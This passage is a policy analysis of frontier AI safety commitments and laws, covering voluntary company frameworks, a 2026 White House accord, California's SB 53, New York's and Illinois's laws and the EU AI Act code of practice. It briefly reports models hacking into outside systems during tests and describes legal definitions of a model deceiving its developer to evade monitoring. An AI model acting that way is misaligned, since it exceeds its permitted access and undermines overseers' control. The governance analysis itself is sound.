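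Developers retreated most from their promises to stop development. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold. In its 2025 framework, for instance, Meta had promised to stop developing any model whose critical risk it could not reduce.

Three of the companies have linked their commitments to what other developers do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its binding commitment to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that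 the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'.

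### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. An executive order in June had already created a testing framework for frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the joint commitment followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

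Each company promised four layers of checks. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, and prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways". An internal team would check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

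The first layer controls access by restricting the model rather than its users. None of the four layers requires a company to vet customers or reserve dangerous abilities for approved customers. A company must fix the problems its auditor finds, but the layers do not require it to report them to a government or keep a written emergency plan. The outside audit is the most substantial promise, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found almost no company with a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

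Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text carried by webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each called the accord "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as more or less complete. Londono (2026), of the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

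### Speed, expertise and easy revision

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. Anthropic had published a framework two years before California passed SB 53. The companies signed the September accord within weeks of the latest disclosures, while Congress could not agree on a law. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The usual worry about writing technical rules into statutes is that they will become outdated in this way. But companies that sign quickly can still be slow to follow through, and the six Seoul signatories without any framework had had up to 19 months to write one.

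Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and a voluntary system does not depend on finding a regulator who can keep up. Trump made this argument after the signing, when he told reporters that it would be "very hard" for an outsider to examine such complex models. Lawmakers have borrowed from developers' expertise. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds, and the EU code calls for measurable levels of risk. Both ideas appeared first in company frameworks.

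The claim that outsiders cannot check the models is weaker, since the accord relies on an outside auditor to check them. Despite their expertise, the companies have also not made very precise promises. The Future of Life Institute found that their thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public often cannot tell which test result would lead to a restriction.

Easy revision is probably the best-supported advantage of voluntary commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Google DeepMind added risks in its revisions that earlier versions had left out, including risks from models that manipulate people and models used only inside the company. No legislature could amend a statute that often, although an agency with rulemaking power might come closer. But the company alone decides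 whether a revision is an improvement, and the pledges to pause were removed through the same process.

Companies have kept some of their promises. Between February 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI published nine reports on people it had caught misusing its models, with details of the groups involved and the accounts it had banned. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, much as described in the 2023 pledges. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not identify the companies or the kinds of incident. Outsiders therefore don't know how useful the sharing has been.

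### Competitive pressure

The main argument against relying on promises is that a careful company loses sales to less careful rivals, while the public may be hardly any safer. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer everyone to be more careful. This argument extends O'Brien and colleagues' worry about restrictions.

Companies use this argument to justify weaker promises, and supporters of regulation use it to justify a law that binds all of them. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation that change "the race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. The companies' position in mid-2026 fits the theory well. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made this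 conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This haste is consistent with competitive pressure, but it could also have come from an internal deadline or poor management.

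Companies that drop a promise have an interest in blaming their rivals, so their explanations are not conclusive. Competition also has not prevented every costly precaution. In 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions and limited who could use it. Restricting access costs a company less than halting development, because it can still serve approved customers and keep working on the next model. This evidence suggests that competition weakens promises to halt development more than promises to restrict access.

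### Companies outside the pledges, and plans out of sight

Voluntary commitments do not bind companies that decline to join. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, and Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets, are not among the signatories of the September 2026 accord. A mandate would only partly solve this problem, because an American law can bind Amazon but has limited force against a Chinese company that publishes its model weights.

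Outsiders can examine the frameworks fairly easily because companies publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria and explained every score. Companies' internal practices are much harder to examine. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not assess how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it had to assume official reports were truthful. Three years after seven companies promised to limit access to weights to staff who need it, outsiders still have no good way to check whether they have done so. The 2026 accord would not change this, because it sends the auditors' findings to each company's own board.

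### When a promise becomes law

Several promises have since become legal duties. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Illinois will require independent audits like those in the accord. The two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index give some idea of the effect on incident planning. In the 2025 edition, the institute found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. By June 2026 the company had published one to comply with Californian and European law. It covered how staff identify an incident, when they notify an "AI Incident Commander", who joins the response team and how the company reports to the authorities. OpenAI, also subject to the California law, still reported no written requirement to notify anyone, so a legal duty does not guarantee a published procedure.

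Enforceable frameworks may also lead companies to promise less. In February 2026, the month after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to pause. However, the company cited competition as its reason, and the timing alone does not show that the law played any part.

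## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, the state adopted Wiener's SB 53, a much less strict law that requires developers to keep their published promises. New York and Illinois have since adopted their own versions of SB 53.

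### SB 1047 and the veto

Before developers trained a covered model, SB 1047 would have required them to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and follow a detailed safety protocol that the attorney general could ask to read in full.

Critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Neither criticism is wholly convincing, because companies that run a model on their own computers can withdraw it, as Microsoft did with Tay and Meta did with Galactica, and the bill's definition of a shutdown excluded copies that the developer did not control. The harder problem, which O'Brien and colleagues raised in 2023, was what would happen to customers who depended on the model.

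In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a large one would face strict rules even when people used it for something harmless. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of what the systems could do and how fast they were improving. His objection about size does not seem to have been decisive, because he later signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computation used in training.

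After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The group reported in June 2025. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to include the group's transparency recommendations, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

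The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. One draft required annual outside audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require audits. A later California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of the risks from their internal models confidential. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers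 Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires all frontier developers to publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and it bars them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also follow their published framework and review it at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally.

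The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

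Two of the ten topics in a framework, securing unreleased model weights and responding to critical safety incidents, deal directly with access and emergencies.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies the weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
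- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a leading model's weights if nobody is hurt, even though the developer can no longer withdraw the model from everyone who has it. If somebody later uses the stolen copy to injure people, the developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident.

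Ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. Urgent reports, which are due within 24 hours, go to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency.

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

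### Requiring a safeguard or a description of one

SB 53 does not require a developer to restrict who can use a model. Each transparency report must list the model's "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses", but a developer with no restrictions can say so. It could sell the model to anyone and still comply, as long as it had not promised otherwise in its framework.

The rule on weights is somewhat stronger because a large developer has to do what its framework describes. Suppose the framework requires two senior engineers to approve every copy of the weights. If a contractor makes a copy with only one approval, the company has broken its framework and faces a penalty. If the framework promised only "appropriate" limits on copying, the attorney general would have to prove that one approval was inappropriate.

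SB 53 comes closest to requiring an incident response plan in its definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". A large developer must implement protocols that cover incidents, so one with nothing in writing about them would be in breach. The law does not specify what the protocols must contain, so they need not name anyone with authority to restrict a model, set a trigger for doing so, or provide for exercises. SB 53 also has no separate duty to contain an incident, so a large developer whose framework contained no specific commitments could report a dangerous model on the fifteenth day and keep selling it.

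Nobody yet knows how little detail a framework can contain and still comply. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and the attorney general could argue that one vague sentence about emergencies does not describe an approach to them. A company can also change its framework without permission and has 30 days to publish the change, so the public may not learn of a weaker safeguard until weeks after the company adopts it.

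### New York's RAISE Act

Amendments in 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's SB 53. The amended act uses much the same definitions and thresholds and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework.

Kodama and Chen identify two main differences from California's requirements. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must be more detailed.

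The most important difference between New York's law and California's may be that New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the law's main definitions, and the legislature must then act on them. If New York's office found that companies were writing only one paragraph about incidents, it might be able to require more without a new statute.

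### The Illinois law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling "because many are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's thresholds, ten framework topics and four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, so it also leaves out thefts of weights that injure nobody. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A company therefore cannot wait for its investigation to finish before the deadline starts to run. As in California, the limit is 24 hours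 if lives are in imminent danger.

From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement similar to New York's. This requirement only partly resembles a licence, because the statement contains no safety plan for the agency to judge. The General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates enactment, required three named contacts and set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

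The duty to publish a framework and the yearly audits both begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reads the unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material departures. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry them out, which outsiders have struggled to learn about several developers.

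An auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework section, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If the framework requires two approvals for each copy of the model weights, the auditor can look for those approvals. The auditor would have little to test on customer checks if the framework didn't require any.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois |
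|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework | Ten topics; the company decides the detail | More detailed than in California | The same ten topics as in California |
| Regular filings include | Summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement, summaries of risks from internal use, redacted audit report |
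| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

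Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the final Illinois law kept the penalties and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

### A patchwork or a common template

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same core template in all three states. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests the states may have coordinated deliberately. A company can handle most of the differences by following the strictest rule, since a report ready within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. It would still have to send versions of the report to different offices while its staff are dealing with an emergency.

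To leave room for a national standard, all three laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California limits this to incident reporting. In Illinois, a federal rule can replace the state's requirements only if it also requires independent audits. Congress could make these provisions irrelevant by overriding state law, as a draft federal bill described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) would do for three years.

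Some opponents think that states should not regulate model development at all. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the US Constitution leaves regulation of the national AI market to Congress and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. Perault and Ramaswamy think proposals like those in California and New York impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefits.

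A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule affects customers in Texas, but those customers also benefit if the rule prevents a disaster. The cost argument is weaker against SB 53 than it would have been against SB 1047, because SB 53 mostly requires large developers to produce documents that the leading ones already published. The firm also invests in AI companies and has an interest in fewer rules.

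### Regulating before the evidence is in

The working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a think-tank study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the phrase and its use in SB 53.

AI changes so fast that a government regulating early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the knowledge that would help a government decide. California's SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and it gives public bodies some means of checking the companies' claims. Legislators can later use this information to write better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI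 safety law* describes the strategy as a way to build up evidence without halting the development of a valuable technology.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He wants the law to hold developers to their safety commitments.

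Bailey's argument is strongest for technical measures. A 2023 statute that prescribed a particular filter for dangerous answers might now require one that attackers can easily bypass. The argument is less convincing for organising an emergency response, because whatever a model can do, someone on duty should have the power to restrict it and know how to reach the authorities. NIST kept the same guide to handling computer security incidents from 2012 to 2025, even though attacks changed a great deal in those years. Legislators could therefore let developers choose their filters and still require a plan with a named decision-maker.

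Whether SB 53 will produce the missing evidence, as claimed, depends on what developers report to the state. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but a regulator would learn more from near misses, which should be far more common. Singer and colleagues point to models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), so the state may have received no mandatory report of one of the year's most informative incidents. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents. Lowering the threshold for reporting would probably help more with this than shortening the deadline.

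California also has limited means of verifying compliance, because SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a developer or order an audit. The state may have to rely heavily on whistleblowers, who can see the unredacted documents and know whether colleagues follow them.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. A contractor who manages the storage of model weights would not have this protection. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

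Singer and colleagues say that, even with SB 53, California still has to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the reports they receive. They add that the state will need a stronger system for evaluating models. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions. One now works at Anthropic, a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

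### Developers as authors of their own rules

Under these laws, companies still decide most of what they have to do. They can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones, and neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law sets a minimum standard that would prevent this.

Supporters can reply that publication puts some pressure on a company with a poor framework, because journalists, customers and investors can compare it with a rival's. The California legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A law that brings the weakest companies up to common practice may be worth having even if it requires little of the best. Public pressure has limits, though. Several developers openly weakened their promises to pause, and customers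 can't compare passages that companies have redacted.

Illinois's audits partly meet the objection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from relying solely on developers' own documents to independent verification. An audit should catch a company that ignores its framework, but it would do less about a company that follows a weak one. New York's detail requirement and its rulemaking office seem better suited to that problem, if the office uses its powers.

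SB 1047 would instead have required every covered developer to be able to shut down its model, though a developer could still have disputed when a shutdown was warranted. By early 2026 many developers could already withdraw a model or return to an earlier version, so such a rule might be easier to comply with now than it would have been in 2024.

### Keeping sensitive plans secret

A good incident response plan would be useful to an attacker. It might show which alerts lead to a restriction, which customers keep their access during an emergency, and who can authorise a shutdown. An attacker who stole the plan could avoid triggering those alerts or pose as one of those customers. If officials collected such plans from every leading developer, the collection would be an attractive target.

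California and Illinois largely avoid this risk by leaving the unredacted text with the companies. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general an express right to read it on request, but neither state's law gives officials such a right. An official would presumably have to use general investigative powers or a lawsuit to obtain it, which could take months.

Even the Illinois audit does not give the state the full plan. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it. A private auditor can therefore read parts of an emergency procedure that the state's emergency agency cannot. One practical advantage is that the auditor reads the plan at the company, so nobody has to send a copy anywhere,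 and a state inspector could work the same way.

Most of the confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the state. California exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and whistleblower reports from its public records law. Only staff with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use. California's legislators said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Illinois has similar exemptions and adds one for any unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes that officials obtain.

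California officials may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and each additional copy could be leaked or stolen. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they may still share it.

States can also help each other by sharing safety information, since an attack through a model can affect more than one state. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is especially concerned about models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. New York is well placed to begin this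 exchange because its financial regulator will also oversee frontier AI.

Using an existing platform would spare each state from building its own secure system, and could reach officials in states with no frontier AI law. But California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency agencies, which may not have access to a system for financial regulators, and a report that is confidential in New York might need separate protection under another state's public records law. The proposal also covers only reports, so it would not give any state the response plans that companies keep to themselves.

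### Reports and enforcement so far

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under it. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that companies comply, because many violations would be hard to see from outside and an investigation could be under way unannounced.

The public also does not know how many incident reports there are, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about them every year, beginning in 2027. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymised account of one incident might identify the company, so the first editions may lack detail. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and Illinois will publish its first summary by January 2029.

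On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight and state authority to order emergency shutdowns (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A shutdown order would be of little use if the developer had never prepared to stop its model, so California may also need something like the duty that Newsom rejected in 2024.

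## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission already has an emergency power like the one Newsom proposed for California. Since August 2026 it has been able to keep a general-purpose model off the EU market on a preliminary finding that its developer has broken the AI Act, if waiting would risk serious harm. The Act's safety duties for such models are binding but short, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

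### A short law and a long code

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. Models above the EU's computing threshold are included unless the AI Office grants the developer a waiver. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against hackers and physical intruders.

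The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that follow the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, with less administrative work and more legal certainty. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing does not give developers immunity.

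The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of mid-2026, Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it committed to giving the AI Office one for any model with systemic risk. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

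A company that declines to sign the code has more freedom over its methods but still has to meet Article 55. Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen suggest that it carry out a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with those in the code. Meta might explain, for example, that it doesn't recheck staff permissions every six months because each permission expires after 30 days. The guidelines also warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

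### Guarding the weights

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory first writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and capable outsiders who don't work for a state. The code defines these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the company. A company that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service must plan for those too.

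Besides keeping a register of copies and reviewing permissions every six months, the company should receive an alert if anyone copies weights to a device it does not manage. It should encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory. It should also limit the amount of data that software with access to the weights can output, so that a thief can't quickly extract a large file.

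Signatories also commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. They commit to training staff to recognise insider threats, periodically testing staff integrity, and limiting how many people can reach the weights without going through hardened software. Models also count as possible insiders, so companies should run them in sandboxes and check training data for signs of tampering.

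These commitments are harder for a company to narrow than its own promises. The code has no exception like the one Anthropic made for certain insiders in 2025, and its definition of insider threats explicitly includes senior researchers and disgruntled employees with access to sensitive resources.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice to the AI Office. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. A closed model can therefore lose its protection under the code when a competitor makes a more capable one available to download.

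### When a developer must restrict its customers

The code requires safety measures to be "appropriate" and to hold up against people who try to defeat them. Its optional examples include vetted access, opening access gradually as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights from public download at first. A developer with good enough filters could comply while selling its model to everyone on the first day.

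Under a stronger rule, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria set in advance. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is close to the requirement in the bill Newsom vetoed that developers be able to shut down a model, although signatories write the criteria themselves.

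METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company could write customer checks into such criteria. A model reaches its example threshold for hacking if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR does not present the draft as an adequate standard, but a signatory that adopted this language would have committed itself to checking customers, which the code does not require.

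### Preparing for a serious incident

The code does not separately require a written incident response plan, but it requires some of what such a plan would contain. Signatories must define who is responsible for managing the response to serious incidents. They can, for example, give the job to senior executives in charge of research or products and have another executive, who does not run those areas, monitor how they manage risk. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

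Signatories have to collect evidence before anything goes wrong, since records of the events before an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. They also commit to watching for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to telling customers how to report problems. Such monitoring could matter a great deal, since in O'Brien and colleagues' first scenario, Company A learned of the dangerous agents from journalists.

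Most near misses fall outside California's reporting rules. Under the code, however, if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its framework and update its report on the model. The AI Office receives the updated report but may not receive a separate account of the near miss.

The measures require less than O'Brien and colleagues recommended. A company can follow them without setting a trigger for shutting down a model, authorizing the team on duty to do it, or holding any exercises. METR's example framework has a separate section on readiness for serious incidents, so some companies may write more than the code requires.

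### What the AI Office receives, and when

The framework that signatories send to the AI Office only has to give a "high-level description" of many of their processes. The report on each model is more detailed and must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, which safeguards the company uses and what their limitations are. The company normally sends this report by the day it releases the model. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim version with the main justification.

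The time allowed for reporting an incident depends on the harm, and it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

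A company must report once it reasonably suspects that the model contributed to an incident, even without proof. To make reporting easier, the code doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Five days after a theft

Suppose a developer sells access to a model through an API and keeps the weights private. An alert shows that a contractor has copied the weights to a personal drive. The security team has to respond "in a timely and effective manner", a standard with no fixed deadline. It might disable the contractor's account, check the register for other missing copies and call the police.

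The company must send its first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities by Saturday 6 March. It must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of the model's involvement. It must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If it doesn't yet know whether the contractor has passed the file on, it can record that as a gap. In California, the same theft would not require a report unless somebody was hurt.

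The developer also has to reconsider whether the model's risks are still acceptable. The developer's filters and account checks do not restrict the stolen copy, so a safety case that relied on them may have failed. The developer must update its report on the model within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send another report at least every four weeks, so the next is due by 3 April. It must send a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June. The company must then keep its records for at least five years.

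Under the code, an incident can count as resolved while a thief still has the model's weights. The code requires measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the remaining risk. If somebody later used the stolen copy to disable a power grid, the developer would have two days to report it after learning of the model's role. The developer's duty to protect the weights might end if the thief posted them online, because the code does not specify who must publish them for the duty to end.

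### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

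The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) covers how the Commission evaluates models. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Before appointing outside experts, it must consider their ties to the developer over at least the previous twelve months.

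The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would trace what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise the developer might learn which abilities officials were testing. But unlogged access to the weights would also help a thief, and the developer would have to rely on the evaluators' own security. Experts must follow appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment.

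Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. This protects the company's right to respond, but makes a fine unlikely while an incident is still unfolding. The Commission can act sooner under its emergency power to keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. It has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

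### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By early September, the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes this as the first reported use of the new powers. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said it had not asked every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

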